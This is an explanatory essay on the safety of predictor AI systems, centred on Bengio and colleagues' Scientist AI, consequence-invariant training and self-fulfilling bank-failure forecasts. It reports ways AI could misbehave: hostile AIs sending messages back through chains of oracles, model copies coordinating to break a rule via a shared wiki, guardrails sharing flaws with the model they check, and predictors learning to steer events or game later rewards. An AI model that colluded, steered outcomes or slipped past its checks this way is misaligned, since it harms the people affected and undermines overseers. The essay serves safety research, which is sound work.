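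One reader replied with an example that involves no bargaining, which makes it more relevant to a system without goals. One oracle predicts share prices and another predicts harvests, each by simulating a world without itself. Suppose both sets of figures happen to encode the same hostile AI. In the harvest oracle's imagined world, the share prices are still published, so the AI comes into being and manipulates harvests until they encode it too. The reverse happens in the share-price oracle's imagined world, so both forecasts are correct. The example shows that such a pair of forecasts would be consistent, but gives no reason to think two systems would ever produce it. Two copies of a predictor could reach a bad pair of answers much more easily in the bank example, where 0.1 and 0.9 are both correct, because each will answer 0.9 if it expects the other to announce 0.9.

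### Messages from a later AI

An oracle can also pass on a hostile message by predicting it accurately. In one of the contest entries described earlier, the oracle predicts the message its users would most want to send back to themselves after a week without an answer. If a hostile AI would take over during that week, the AI would write the message and could use it to persuade people in the present to build that AI sooner.

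Armstrong described how a series of oracles could carry such a message further back. If each oracle predicts two days ahead and a hostile AI will appear tomorrow, today's oracle gives a message that brings the AI into existence today. Yesterday's oracle was also predicting today, so the AI could have used that oracle in the same way, and then each earlier one. Such a chain can make a hostile AI appear sooner but cannot create one that would never have appeared. It also works only if the AI would spend effort in its own world, where people erased the message, to benefit a world where they read it.

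Some remedies would require a lot of coordination. The question could stipulate that every message any oracle publishes during the forecast period is erased, but then somebody has to identify all the oracles. Developers could agree on one date that no forecast may reach past, which would break the chain at that date. They could also limit forecasts to a few minutes ahead. A reader suggested that whenever a forecast covering N days is erased, the oracle's owners should stop using oracles for N days and compensate their clients from insurance.

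A future AI can influence a single probability much less than it can influence a letter. If there is a 1 percent chance that a hostile AI will decide the bank's fate, a forecast that would otherwise be 0.4 ends up between 0.396 and 0.406. A Scientist AI answers in probabilities, which limits this influence. However, Bengio and colleagues point out that a user could recover ordinary next-word prediction from the Predictor by asking how likely each possible next word is. A scaffold that wrote the users' future letter this way would produce the hostile AI's letter about one time in a hundred.

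### Do copies coordinate in practice?

Acausal trade requires copies to make matching choices without communicating. People often do this by choosing whatever stands out, which game theorists call a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) studies language models in games of this kind. According to *More than Independent* (2026), Ballestero and colleagues found that two copies of the same model agree on an answer much more often than two people do. Agreement was weaker when the copies had to choose the same exact scheme for hiding messages, or when the partner was an unfamiliar model. The weaker agreement is mildly reassuring about the risk of copies coordinating on a hidden design for an AI, but not about the risk of them coordinating on a round number such as 1.

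*More than Independent* tested whether groups of 2 to 128 copies would break an explicit rule by passing answers through a shared wiki. When the wiki was empty, a copy could pass an answer to one looking for it only if both picked the same page title. Once there were notes to read, copies also followed precedent. In groups of 64 copies of the model Gemma 3 27B, copies that read a page in the first round and received an answer in the second were more likely to post that answer if the page had more notes.

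Agents do not always coordinate, though. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) tested groups of agents that had to find a target number by guessing. Agents based on the reasoning model Qwen3 tended to get stuck because they could not reconcile a sensible search strategy with guesses about what the others would do. An extra line in the prompt made them more reliable.

All these models had a task to accomplish, which a Predictor would not, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether copies of a Predictor would ever collude. The finding that copies answer alike applies even more strongly to a stateless Predictor, because it gives every copy of a question the same answer. Matching answers alone were enough to change 0.4 to 2/3.

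### A world with no powerful AI

Evan Hubinger and colleagues think the imagined world should contain no powerful AI. They concluded in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that imagining people ignoring one predictor isn't enough.

A deleted answer can still get out indirectly. If another company's system predicts that the deleted answer would have been 0.9 and publishes that guess, depositors react as if they had seen the original. Systems with similar training may also give similar answers, so a predictor could treat a rival's published forecast as its own. Predictors that model one another also create a regress, and cutting it off at some depth requires an unchecked assumption about the innermost predictor.

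A predicted AI could also be hostile, and the better the work a user asks for, the more likely it is that an AI produced it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess, whose players would almost certainly have been human in 1990 and machines in 2022. Excluding hostile AIs would be enough to avoid this danger. The stricter condition is meant to stop forecasts from fulfilling themselves through other systems.

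To get such a world from a model that can condition only on observations, users have to describe events that would make powerful AI unlikely. Suggested events include a disaster that destroys the chip factories and a nuclear war that leaves enough AI safety researchers alive to continue their work. These premises have three drawbacks.

The hardest problem to avoid is that a hidden AI could fake the evidence for any of these scenarios. Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance that such an AI already exists and would produce whatever observations the user describes. If the user describes a disaster that is just as improbable, the model should consider it about as likely that the AI faked the reports as that the disaster happened. A premise meant to remove AI from the imagined world would then leave about a 50% chance that an AI controls it. Users may also misjudge how improbable their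 premise is to the model, which could have better information about international politics. Setting the story in the past lowers the chance of a hidden AI, but a model that treats its own existence as a fact might assume a history that leads to its creation.

The imagined world would also differ from ours in ways that affect the answer. If an earthquake has destroyed the world's chip factories, the slump that follows may well give the bank a 0.7 chance of failure. The premise is also useless for one of the Scientist AI's two main purposes, checking whether another AI's code would do damage, because the imagined world has to include that other AI.

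A Scientist AI would have an advantage here because its language distinguishes facts from reports. Users could stipulate that no powerful AI exists, instead of describing news that suggests this. But the Predictor would still have to explain why its dataset is full of records about AI systems, much as it had to explain newspaper reports of an announcement that nobody had made.

### Keeping track of versions

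The 2026 design leaves other AIs in the world and tracks which version of the system released each answer. Bengio and colleagues label each answer with n, the number of records in the training dataset of the version that released it. They consider only causal models in which a version's answers do not cause any of its own n records, though an earlier version's answers may.

For example, suppose a version of the predictor with 1,000 records announced 0.4 in March, and record 1,001 describes the withdrawals that followed. A later version with 1,200 records can attribute the withdrawals to the March announcement, but it cannot attribute any of its records to its own answers. If it assumes that it will announce 0.9 tomorrow, its beliefs about March don't change. A separate problem arises when many such records accumulate.

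The label identifies a version and a question, but not a copy. If both regulators put the same question to copies of the same version, the model has one variable for the answer. Supposing silence then removes both announcements and gives 0.4, while supposing a figure q sets both announcements to q and gives the curve f. This works for identical copies only if the questions are worded the same way. If one regulator asks whether the bank will fail and the other asks whether it will survive, there are two variables, and the guardrail removes only one answer at a time. When it removes the first, depositors still hear that the bank has a 1/3 chance of survival, so the chance of failure "without" the first answer is 2/3. The scaffold would have to recognise equivalent questions and intervene on all their answers together.

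Other companies' systems have no such label. The model treats them as part of the world, like depositors, so their reactions to an announcement count among its consequences. If a rival repeats the forecast, the curve already includes the effect. As long as the Predictor forecasts the rivals correctly, this deals with the indirect effects that worried Hubinger and colleagues, and nobody has to imagine a world without those rivals.

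A rival that makes its own choice among several correct answers is harder to handle. Suppose depositors panic if *either* of two companies publishes a figure above one half, and the bank's chance of failure is then 0.9. One company's scaffold follows the safety rule and would release 0.1 if it could. If the other company releases 0.9, then 0.9 becomes the only correct answer, and the safety rule can no longer select 0.1.

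Bengio and colleagues state their safety guarantee for a single Predictor and leave to future work whether it holds when several interact. The guarantee could break down even if every company stayed within its own limit. Two systems that each added 0.55 to the log-odds of the bank failing would both satisfy a limit of 0.9. But if their effects added up, together they would raise the bank's chance of failure from 0.4 to 2/3.

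### One instance checking another

The guardrail has a related weakness because, in the system the safety theorem covers, the same network estimates both the answer and whether releasing it would do harm.

Suppose a Predictor misses a kind of danger in 1 case out of 100. If an equally reliable second check made independent mistakes, both would miss the danger in 1 case out of 10,000. But if four fifths of the mistakes come from a flaw that the two share, both would miss it in about 80 cases out of 10,000, and adding ten more checks with the same flaw would hardly change that. Putting the same question to another copy would add nothing. The guardrail uses a different question, about harm, which helps when the flaw affects only one of the two answers.

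Training a second Predictor from scratch would remove some shared mistakes, such as those from the network's random starting parameters, but not mistakes in the posterior. If the dataset contains too little about bank runs, every Predictor trained well on it will misjudge them in the same way, and better training will make the Predictors' mistakes more alike. For a check with independent errors, developers would need different data, a different prior, or people who investigate the case themselves.

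Shared errors also make it less reassuring that a disaster would require many mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users before a certain severe harm occurred. If the mistakes were independent and each had a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They call the figure illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence. A single flaw, such as a failure to notice harm that builds up slowly, could cause all 10,000 mistakes, and the chance of the disaster would then be close to the chance of the flaw.

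In other uses, shared errors are safer than independent ones. *Conditioning Predictive Models* considers splitting a research problem among many runs of a model, where even one run that imitates a hostile AI could be fatal. If each of 100 runs has an independent 1 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent. If either all the runs do so or none do, the chance stays at 1 percent. A majority vote among similar runs helps when errors are independent, but only if a single run that imitates a hostile AI is not catastrophic in itself. Such a run might be catastrophic if, for example, the imitated AI tried to hack the computers running the model.

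Developers could measure how often two checks fail on the same cases by running both on a large set of cases with known outcomes. If each check misses 1 in 100 dangerous cases, 10,000 such cases should produce about one joint miss if the errors are independent, and about 80 if four fifths of each check's misses come from a shared flaw. This test would be practical for faulty code or road traffic, but not for catastrophes that have never happened, because there are no known outcomes to test against.

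## 2026: Training that never sees the consequences of its answers

A guardrail checks the answers of an existing Predictor. Bengio and colleagues also restrict how developers produce the Predictor. Developers may train it to forecast the effects of its released answers, but they may never select it based on the actual effects of those answers.

When asked how likely the original bank would be to fail if 0.9 were announced, a good Predictor answers 0.76. Training can teach it this by penalising any other answer, and the penalty is the same whether the developers dread bank failures or profit from them. The trading firm, by contrast, kept the version that had earned it the most from bank runs.

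LawZero's plain-language account uses a broader definition, in which a system "cares" about consequences if they influence its outputs in any way. By that definition, even an honest forecast of 2/3 counts as caring, since the answer would be 0.4 if depositors didn't react. The formal paper's definition is more useful. It allows consequences to affect the right answer but not which Predictor training selects.

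### What developers may not do

Requirement 3.36 covers three parts of training: the objective (the score that training is meant to improve), the update rule (which changes the network after each batch of questions), and the rule for choosing among checkpoints (the versions of the network that developers save during training). None of these may contain a signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a Predictor because of the consequences of releasing its answers. The ban covers actual, predicted and desired consequences.

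| What developers might do | Does the requirement allow it? |
|---|---|
| Train the Predictor to say how likely failure would be after an announcement of 0.9 | Yes |
| Reward it when the banks it forecasts survive | No |
| Compare checkpoints on a fixed set of old bank records | Yes |
| Compare checkpoints by the accuracy of their published forecasts | No |
| Reward answers that should make its own later forecasts easier | No |
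| Let the scaffold withhold an answer that would start a run | Yes, because this happens outside training |

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) gave two conditions. During training, the system must have no two-way interaction with the world, so it cannot learn from the errors of its live forecasts. It must also not work out, inside its own model, how a biased answer now could reduce its errors later. The second condition matters as much as the first, because a system trained to work this out might bias its answers so that engineers gave it more computing power, even if it had never published anything. Fornasiere and colleagues call the permitted kind of training myopic, meaning it concerns only the accuracy of the answer to the current question, given the data at hand.

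Rewarding the Predictor for good outcomes would also make its answers depend on their effects. If developers rewarded it whenever a bank survived, for example, training would teach it to announce a zero chance of failure for every bank like the original one, because that announcement gives the lowest actual chance of failure, 0.4. In this design, only the scaffold takes outcomes into account.

### Swapping one future for another

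Selecting a Predictor "because of" consequences is hard to define mathematically, since almost anything in training might happen to correlate with them. LawZero's researchers use symmetry instead. Fornasiere and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. Their example is a classifier whose developers put double weight on one class. If a bank has a 0.4 chance of failure, the best answer under the ordinary logarithmic score is 0.4. If developers double the penalty for missing a failure, the best answer rises to 0.57, although the evidence has not changed.

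The formal definition applies this idea to futures that the prior cannot tell apart. Suppose two identical banks, North and South, are in trouble, and exactly one will fail this month. Depositors flee whichever looks weaker. If the system announces a probability q that North will be the one to fail, the true chance is

0.1 + 0.8q

By symmetry, the chance is 0.5 if the system announces nothing, and 0.5 is also the only consistent prediction. The test then has five steps:

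1. List the possible worlds. Each one settles every statement about the past and the future, including which answers the system releases. The prior gives weights to sets of these worlds.
2. Choose a shuffle, written σ, which pairs off the worlds. Every world goes to exactly one world with the same past, and every set of worlds keeps its total prior weight. Here, a world where North fails goes to one where South fails, and the announcements about the two banks change places as well.
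3. Translate the questions to match. "Will North fail?" becomes "Will South fail?"
4. Build the shuffled Predictor, σQ, which answers each question as Q answers the translation. If Q gives North a 0.7 chance of failure and South 0.3, then σQ gives North 0.3 and South 0.7.
5. Compare how training treats the two. The objective must give Q and σQ the same score. If an update has some chance of turning Q into a new Predictor, it must have the same chance of turning σQ into the shuffled version of that new Predictor.

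A training process that passes for every possible shuffle is consequence-invariant. A single Predictor is also consequence-invariant if shuffling leaves all its answers unchanged. Bengio and colleagues don't require this of a Predictor during training, because a network that starts with random answers will almost certainly fail. A poor Predictor can also pass, for example by answering 0.5 to every question.

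Many exchanges do not count as shuffles. For example, the original bank fails with probability 0.4 and survives with probability 0.6, so swapping failure and survival would change the weights. But in the model, all chance events come from noise variables that behave like fair coins, and flipping any set of future coins is a valid shuffle. So there are plenty of shuffles, though many of them turn a familiar event into one without a name.

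### Why the posterior passes and a bet on North does not

Proposition 5.3 states that the posterior, the target of training, is consequence-invariant. The proof takes a few lines. Let D be the dataset, x the context of a question and y the event it asks about. The posterior's answer to the shuffled question is

P(σy | σx, D) = P₀(σy and σx and D) / P₀(σx and D)

where P₀ is the prior. The dataset belongs to the past, and shuffles leave the past alone, so D is the same as σD. Both the numerator and the denominator are then prior weights of shuffled events. Shuffling does not change prior weights, so we can drop every σ and get

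P₀(y and x and D) / P₀(x and D) = P(y | x, D)

which is the answer to the original question. For the two banks, this means that the posterior has to give North and South the same chance of failure.

Claim 5.5 concerns training that rewards outcomes. Suppose a firm has bet that North will fail. A version of the Predictor that announces a probability of 1 for this failure makes it happen 90 percent of the time, while the shuffled version announces zero and makes it happen 10 percent of the time. Both forecasts are off by ten percentage points, so a consequence-invariant objective would have to score them equally. The firm keeps the first version, so its objective is not consequence-invariant. More generally, an objective that scores one of two equally likely outcomes higher would favour the other Predictor if the outcomes were swapped, which a consequence-invariant objective cannot do. Bengio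 and colleagues call this a claim because the argument is partly informal.

The argument does not obviously cover the reward that matters most for a forecaster. Suppose developers score published forecasts about North by squared error. The honest announcement of 0.5 has an expected error of 0.25, while announcing either 0 or 1 has an expected error of 0.10, because the resulting run makes the outcome more predictable. This score therefore rewards steering, which Requirement 3.36 forbids. But it rewards steering equally whichever bank fails, so swapping North and South does not expose the problem. A less obvious shuffle might, but the paper doesn't work through one, and it leaves exactly how the plain requirement and the formal definition relate to future work. Developers therefore can't use the formal test as a replacement for the plain rule.

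The formal test is stricter than the plain rule in another respect. Suppose 90 percent of the training questions about these banks concern North. A Predictor that is right about South but 0.2 too high for North has an average squared error of 0.036 against the posterior. The shuffled Predictor makes the same mistake about South instead, so its average squared error is 0.004. The objective treats the two differently even though training rewards no outcome. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to ask each question as often as its shuffled counterpart. They also want a minimum share of questions about harm, and every counterpart of those questions would need the same share. Matching these frequencies will be difficult in practice, because people write far more about some possible futures than about others.

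### A marker that forecasts can push

Example 5.6 returns to the marker that moves left or right along a line. The chance of a step to the right equals the announced probability, within limits of 1/4 and 3/4, so every announcement in that range is correct. Accuracy therefore does not prevent steering here, and the example tests whether invariance does. (The paper's printed formula gives one minus the announcement, but reversing an inequality sign fixes this.)

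The shuffle is a mirror. It flips all the coins that decide the steps and replaces every announced probability q with 1 − q, so a step right becomes a step left and position 5 becomes position −5. A consequence-invariant Predictor has to satisfy

Q(right | marker at z) = 1 − Q(right | marker at −z)

At the centre, where z is zero, the Predictor can only answer 1/2. Elsewhere, if it pushes the marker one way, it must push it equally hard the other way at the matching position on the other side. To steer the marker to position 10 from everywhere, it would have to push right at −5, at zero and at 5. The equation rules this out, because a Predictor that announces 3/4 at −5 must announce 1/4 at 5.

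A Predictor that steers the marker towards the centre passes. It can announce 1/4 when the marker is to the right of centre, 3/4 when it is to the left, and 1/2 when it is in the middle. After 100 steps, the marker would be within two places of the centre about 96 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent if the Predictor always announced 1/2. A Predictor that always pushes the marker outwards also passes, and sends it off in whichever direction it first steps. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the mirror does not protect against steering towards a target that it leaves in place.

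Example 5.7 removes this gap by bending the line into a ring and moving the marker by a random amount just after the system's release, so that the marker is equally likely to start anywhere on the ring. A shuffle can change the random amount without changing the announcements, so an invariant Predictor has to give the same answer at every position and cannot steer the marker toward any of them. It could still announce 3/4 everywhere, which on a ring of twelve positions would send the marker round about four times in 100 steps, but the marker would still be equally likely to finish at any position.

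The ring works because its positions are interchangeable. The outcomes people most want to protect, such as a bank's survival or human control over AI, are more like the centre of the line. They rarely have an equally likely counterpart, and nobody can give them one by adding a random offset to the world.

Both examples also assume an invariant *Predictor*, while the design requires only invariant *training*. If the starting networks have no overall bias to the left or right, invariant training is equally likely to produce a Predictor that steers to 10 or one that steers to −10, but it may still produce either. This symmetry doesn't determine how likely training is to produce a Predictor that steers at all.

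### Keeping forecasts from rewriting the past

Bengio and colleagues suggest one way of meeting the plain requirement. It splits the Predictor's answers into two groups. Q_past contains its answers about the dataset, what caused it and the mechanisms that explain it, while Q_future contains its answers about later events. The objective is

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

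where sg is a stop-gradient, which treats beliefs about the past as constants while training adjusts answers about the future.

The Predictor's estimates about the original bank's accounts, including a 0.25 chance of concealed fraud, imply a 0.4 chance of failure if nobody announces anything. If it forecasts 0.5 instead, training could remove the inconsistency by lowering the forecast to 0.4 or by raising the chance of fraud to 0.375, which would justify the 0.5. The stop-gradient allows only the first correction. Evidence about the past determines the estimate of fraud, which then determines the forecast. If the forecast could also change the estimate of fraud, training might favour an explanation of the past because of what it implied about the effects of an answer.

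This depends on the design's assumption that future events follow mechanisms already at work in the past, because the second half of the objective has to derive its forecasts from those mechanisms. Bengio and colleagues say they have not yet analysed whether the construction satisfies the formal definition.

The separation would also be only approximate in practice if a single network gave both kinds of answer, because its beliefs about fraud and its forecasts of failure would depend on the same parameters. An update that lowers the forecast would usually shift the belief about fraud a little, even with the stop-gradient in place, though the first half of the objective should push the belief back. Separate networks would keep the two apart more cleanly, but the second would have to relearn much of what the first had learned.

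### How much the property rules out

All of these guarantees depend on the prior. In the marker example, the mirror is a valid shuffle only because the prior assigns equal probability to announcements of q and 1 − q. If the prior instead assigned probability 1 to the system announcing 3/4 at every step, the posterior probability of a move to the right would be 3/4 at each step. A Predictor that matched this posterior would pass the test while its announcements pushed the marker steadily to the right.

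Bengio and colleagues concede the point, and argue that any definition the posterior always satisfies must depend on the prior. They propose starting from a broad prior that favours theories only for being short. Such a prior should contain many symmetries, but it may still favour some futures over others, and the definition allows the posterior to favour the same ones. The paper also excludes the case where someone deliberately builds the prior, or selects the data, so that the posterior steers events.

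The property is also hard to test from the outside. To show that a Predictor's answers break the symmetry, an auditor would have to find a shuffle that moves the relevant event and still preserves the logic of the whole world. Even that would not prove that the training was biased, because fair training can produce a Predictor that breaks the symmetry. Bengio and colleagues accept that the property would be hard to certify from behaviour, and hope instead to write an objective that has it by definition. They say they may eventually want a weaker version of the property.

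That is a reasonable answer for signals that appear in the training code, since an auditor can check whether any data from after the release enters the objective or the choice of checkpoint. But the code won't show why a team abandoned one training recipe for another. If the team switched after seeing how the last system's forecasts turned out, the consequences of those forecasts would have influenced the choice. The paper's introduction rules out letting deployment results shape the selection of future Predictors, but Requirement 3.36 as worded covers only the training process. An audit would need to include the developers' decisions as well as their code.

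The definition also places no constraint on cases where the past already settles the future. If a law passed last year closes a bank on the 30th whatever anyone does, no shuffle leads to a world where it stays open. Bengio and colleagues reply that an outcome the system can influence is not settled in this sense, because its released answers belong to the future. This reply covers the extreme case, but most real events are only partly settled by the past. A shuffle can exchange the original bank's failure only for another event with the same weight, and the limited set of questions the Predictor can take may not include one that describes that event. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it.

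### Steering that nobody rewarded

The Predictor might also learn to use its answers to steer events, even if training never rewards it for doing so. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that the network starts out random, so it almost certainly has no coherent goals at first, and that training aims to turn it into a disinterested scientist. The danger is that it picks up goals along the way.

*Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that the model that fits the data best may well be a consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses its outputs for their results, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb. A reader objected that developers usually fit predictors to past observations and then extrapolate, so such a predictor isn't an agent trying to make its forecasts come true. The post's argument covers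 these predictors too, since it doesn't depend on training that rewards consequences, and Requirement 3.36 doesn't address it.

Bengio and colleagues reply that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes, and that very few possible Predictors would make the necessary combination. The paper's safety bound assumes that, among Predictors with about the same training loss, training multiplies the share of dangerous ones by at most a fixed factor. Bengio and colleagues expect this factor to be small because no training signal points towards the dangerous ones.

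As in the mental-health chatbot example, the mistakes need not be independent, because a short rule can coordinate many answers. A Predictor can steer the marker to position 10 by announcing 3/4 when the marker is below 10 and 1/4 when it is above. If 100 announcements each independently had an even chance of pushing the right way, all 100 would do so about once in 10^30 tries. But if the rule takes 20 bits to write down, and each extra bit halves a rule's chance of appearing, the rule would appear about once in a million tries.

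Real networks seem to be closer to the second case. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes a recurring finding that the usual ways of building and training networks strongly favour simple functions. Bengio and colleagues' more detailed bound includes a separate term for an uneven starting distribution, but they don't estimate the size of that term. They can also reply that training penalises a simple steering rule wherever it disagrees with the posterior on the training questions. So the most worrying candidates are simple rules that rarely conflict with the posterior, and we learn little about how common those are by counting independent mistakes.

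### Replies and missing experiments

No one appears to have published an experiment that tests consequence-invariance. When LawZero announced the paper in July 2026, it called the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, and said the team had proposed experiments to test those assumptions. LawZero's plain-language account makes a stronger claim, that Scientist AI training "does not produce a schemer", while the paper argues only that a dangerous Predictor is improbable under its assumptions. LawZero has published experiments with dropout and noise, but they test whether a model can detect a sign that it is in training, not consequence-invariance.

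Bengio and colleagues propose several tests. Some check whether the Predictor understands statements as intended, for instance whether its answers stay the same when a question is paraphrased or translated. Others concern the safety bound. Developers could train many networks from different random starts, group them by training loss and search each group for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it. Researchers could also check whether quantities that training uses, such as gradient size, predict which networks in a group are dangerous. If they do, training could accidentally favour dangerous networks.

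Later papers have not filled the gap. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, present consequence-invariant training as a distinctive feature of the design and say it removes incentives to manipulate people, but they report no test of it. Heitzig engages with the design more closely and proposes that the system release a set of probabilities, chosen by a fixed rule, so it never has to pick one self-fulfilling figure. Heitzig would score the network on what happens, as long as no gradient passes through the choice of which answer to release.

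That proposal would relax the requirement considerably. Each update would ignore the effect of the released answer, but developers who compared whole networks by their total score would again favour networks that made events more predictable. Heitzig also notes that the system gets an outcome to learn from only for the answer it releases.

Bengio told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in April 2026 that building the system and strengthening the demonstration would require a lot of engineering over the coming year or two. Researchers could start with the marker, which would take little computing power. They could train a few thousand small Predictors on simulated markers, then count how many steer towards 10, towards −10 and towards the centre. Unequal counts for 10 and −10 would suggest that the training or the starting networks favoured one side, and a high count for the centre would show that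 the definition allows a lot of steering.

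## When released predictions enter later training data

Developers can isolate a single training run from the effects of its own forecasts, but they will have to retrain the Predictor over time. Banks change, so a version trained on data that stop in 2026 will predict their behavior poorly in 2030. Each new version will therefore learn from data about a world that earlier versions' answers have already changed.

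Bengio and colleagues require that a version's dataset stay fixed during training and that nobody add the effects of that version's answers to it. If people later observe those effects, they may include them as ordinary records in a larger dataset for a later run. The larger dataset also keeps all the old records.

This helps the second version, which has records of how depositors reacted to a new kind of forecaster, while the first had to predict their reaction. But the formal test of consequence-invariance applies to one run at a time. Its shuffles don't change the past, which includes everything the first version did to the banks by the time developers train the second. So every run could pass the test even if the series as a whole changed the world a great deal.

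### From 40 failures to 67

Suppose a regulator publishes forecasts every year for many banks like the original one. Developers retrain the system each year, and it reports the failure rate in its training records. The first version learned from records from before any forecasts, so it answers 0.4, and 56 percent of the banks fail after that forecast is published. If the second version learns only from that year, it answers 0.56, and the failure rate rises again. The table compares retraining on only the latest year with retraining on all the records, assuming the same number of banks each year and one year of records from before the first forecast.

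| Version | Answer after training on the latest year | Answer after training on all years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.560 | 0.480 |
| 3 | 0.624 | 0.517 |
| 4 | 0.650 | 0.540 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 0.592 |

In both columns the forecasts and the failure rate rise together towards 2/3, although nobody rewarded any version for bank failures. Keeping the old records slows the rise but makes the forecasts less accurate in the meantime. The tenth version in the right-hand column forecasts 0.592 when the true chance is 0.637.

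A good Predictor would use the regulator's announcements as well as the failure counts, since its records include both. The second version could compare a failure rate of 0.40 without forecasts with 0.56 after an announcement of 0.4. If it assumed that the failure rate changes linearly with the announced forecast, it could calculate the rate for any announcement, and the scaffold could immediately find 2/3, the forecast that matches the failure rate it produces. The forecasts would then be accurate much sooner, but the extra failures would also happen sooner unless the guardrail withheld the answer.

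Old records matter more for the bank with nervous depositors, where forecasts of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would each be correct if announced. Suppose the system has announced 0.1 for ten years, and then a crisis unrelated to its forecasts makes 55 percent of such banks fail. A version trained only on that year announces 0.55, and even if the crisis is over, the failure rate climbs to 90 percent within three years and stays there. A version that averaged all eleven years would announce 0.14, and the failure rate would return to 10 percent.

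Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt proved in 2020 that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how far outcomes shift when the model changes by one unit, γ is the minimum curvature of the training loss, and β limits how fast the loss's slope can change. For squared error on one announced probability, γ and β are equal, so the condition is the same limit on the curve's slope as for repeated correction, and the original bank meets it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that the guarantee no longer holds if any of the assumptions fails. For example, with the event that happens only if the announced probability is below one half, retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A neural network's loss generally lacks the required curvature, so the theorem applies less well to a real Predictor than to the bank example.

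Earlier data can also help when the latest data alone would make forecasts unstable. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) showed that retraining on data from several earlier versions reaches a stable point in a broader class of problems. Suppose the chance of a traffic jam falls by 1.2 percentage points for every point added to the forecast, because drivers avoid the road. Retraining on the latest records makes the forecasts swing ever more widely, while retraining on the average of the last two batches makes them settle.

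### Keeping the version that did best

So far the developers have kept each new version without checking how accurate its published forecasts were. Suppose they now compare two training recipes. One uses the ordinary logarithmic score, and the other doubles the penalty for missing a failure, which raises every forecast.

On old records that no forecast influenced, the ordinary recipe gives a failure probability of 0.40, with an average squared error of 0.240. The recipe with the doubled penalty gives 0.57, with an error of 0.269, so the developers would reject it. After release and repeated retraining on the latest records, the ordinary recipe settles at 2/3, with an error of 0.222. The doubled-penalty recipe settles at 0.85, with an error of 0.204, because the larger run makes failure more predictable. Developers who trusted the published results would keep it, and about 7 more banks per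 hundred would fail than under the ordinary recipe.

They could repeat the comparison with a tripled penalty, then a larger one. Each step would bring the forecast closer to 1, which has the lowest error, 0.200. The selection would happen between training runs, so every run could be free of any signal about consequences.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proved that retraining can settle on the model with the highest error after release. Suppose a bank's chance of failure is 0.2 + 0.6q, where q is the announced probability of failure. Retraining leads to 0.5, the only prediction that matches the resulting chance of failure, with an expected squared error of 0.25. Announcing either 0 or 1 gives an error of 0.20. Developers who chose models by their error after release would therefore move away from the only accurate forecast, and small accidents early on could determine whether their predictions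 moved toward 0 and prevented bank runs or toward 1 and caused them.

### An early experiment

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested which training methods would exploit this kind of advantage, using two very small problems in which a learner could make its own future tasks easier.

In one problem, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. In the other problem, the learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by one point in the next round. The researchers set the learner to maximise only its current reward, so it should always defect.

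With ordinary training, learners passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They did not change the reward, yet many learners now lowered their current score to raise a later one. This happened more often with larger populations and more frequent copying.

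This happened even with copying after every round, when a learner had no time to profit from its own sacrifice. The researchers suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to have a high reward when learners are compared. A similar correlation affected Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience. Without any copying, 10 of 30 runs ended with the learner mostly cooperating when the researchers gave it a start that favoured cooperation. Without that start, the learners always learned to defect.

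The proposed fix, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment, so that the next learner to arrive benefits from any sacrifice. This brought the results of both tests close to those of ordinary training. But with ten learners and copying after every round, the learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

Context swapping did not work in a larger simulation of a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Readers became more interested in topics the service showed them, and those who liked the top article came back more often. Population-based training improved the service's accuracy faster, but it also changed the readers faster, and after a few hundred steps usually only one type of reader was left. Population-based training caused this extra change only among learners that were more than 60 percent accurate, so a weak system might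 pass a test that a stronger one would fail. Swapping made little difference to these changes, and the researchers think it is unsuitable here because the copies of the service drift apart and may need different recommendations.

Swapping would fail for another reason in the bank example. In both small problems, the benefit comes a round later, when another learner can receive it. But a forecast that causes a bank run improves its own score, so moving each version to a different regulator every month would not remove the advantage of announcing 1.

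### Learning from earlier models' words

Later versions may also learn from text and data that earlier ones produced. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the decline of generative models when each generation trains on more AI-generated data. Suppose the first version of the bank forecaster answered 0.4, and each later version learned only from 100 imaginary banks that its predecessor had simulated. The second version might see 43 failures and answer 0.43, and the third might see 38 and answer 0.38. Without data from real banks to correct these sampling errors, some version would eventually answer 0 or 1, and every later one would repeat it. The series would end at 1 in 40 percent of cases.

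*Context Collapse* (2026) proves that in linear regression, the error grows without limit if each generation's data replace the last, while keeping all the data almost surely prevents collapse. Researchers dispute how far such results extend. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulating data only delays collapse, and a result in which collapse persists even when real and generated data are mixed. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) studies which conditions prevent collapse when training treats real and generated data alike.

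A Scientist AI should handle this fairly well, since its dataset keeps the old records and labels who said what. But the rise from 40 failures to 67 is a different problem, because those failures really happened. A filter for AI-generated text would not remove them, and collecting more real data would add more of them.

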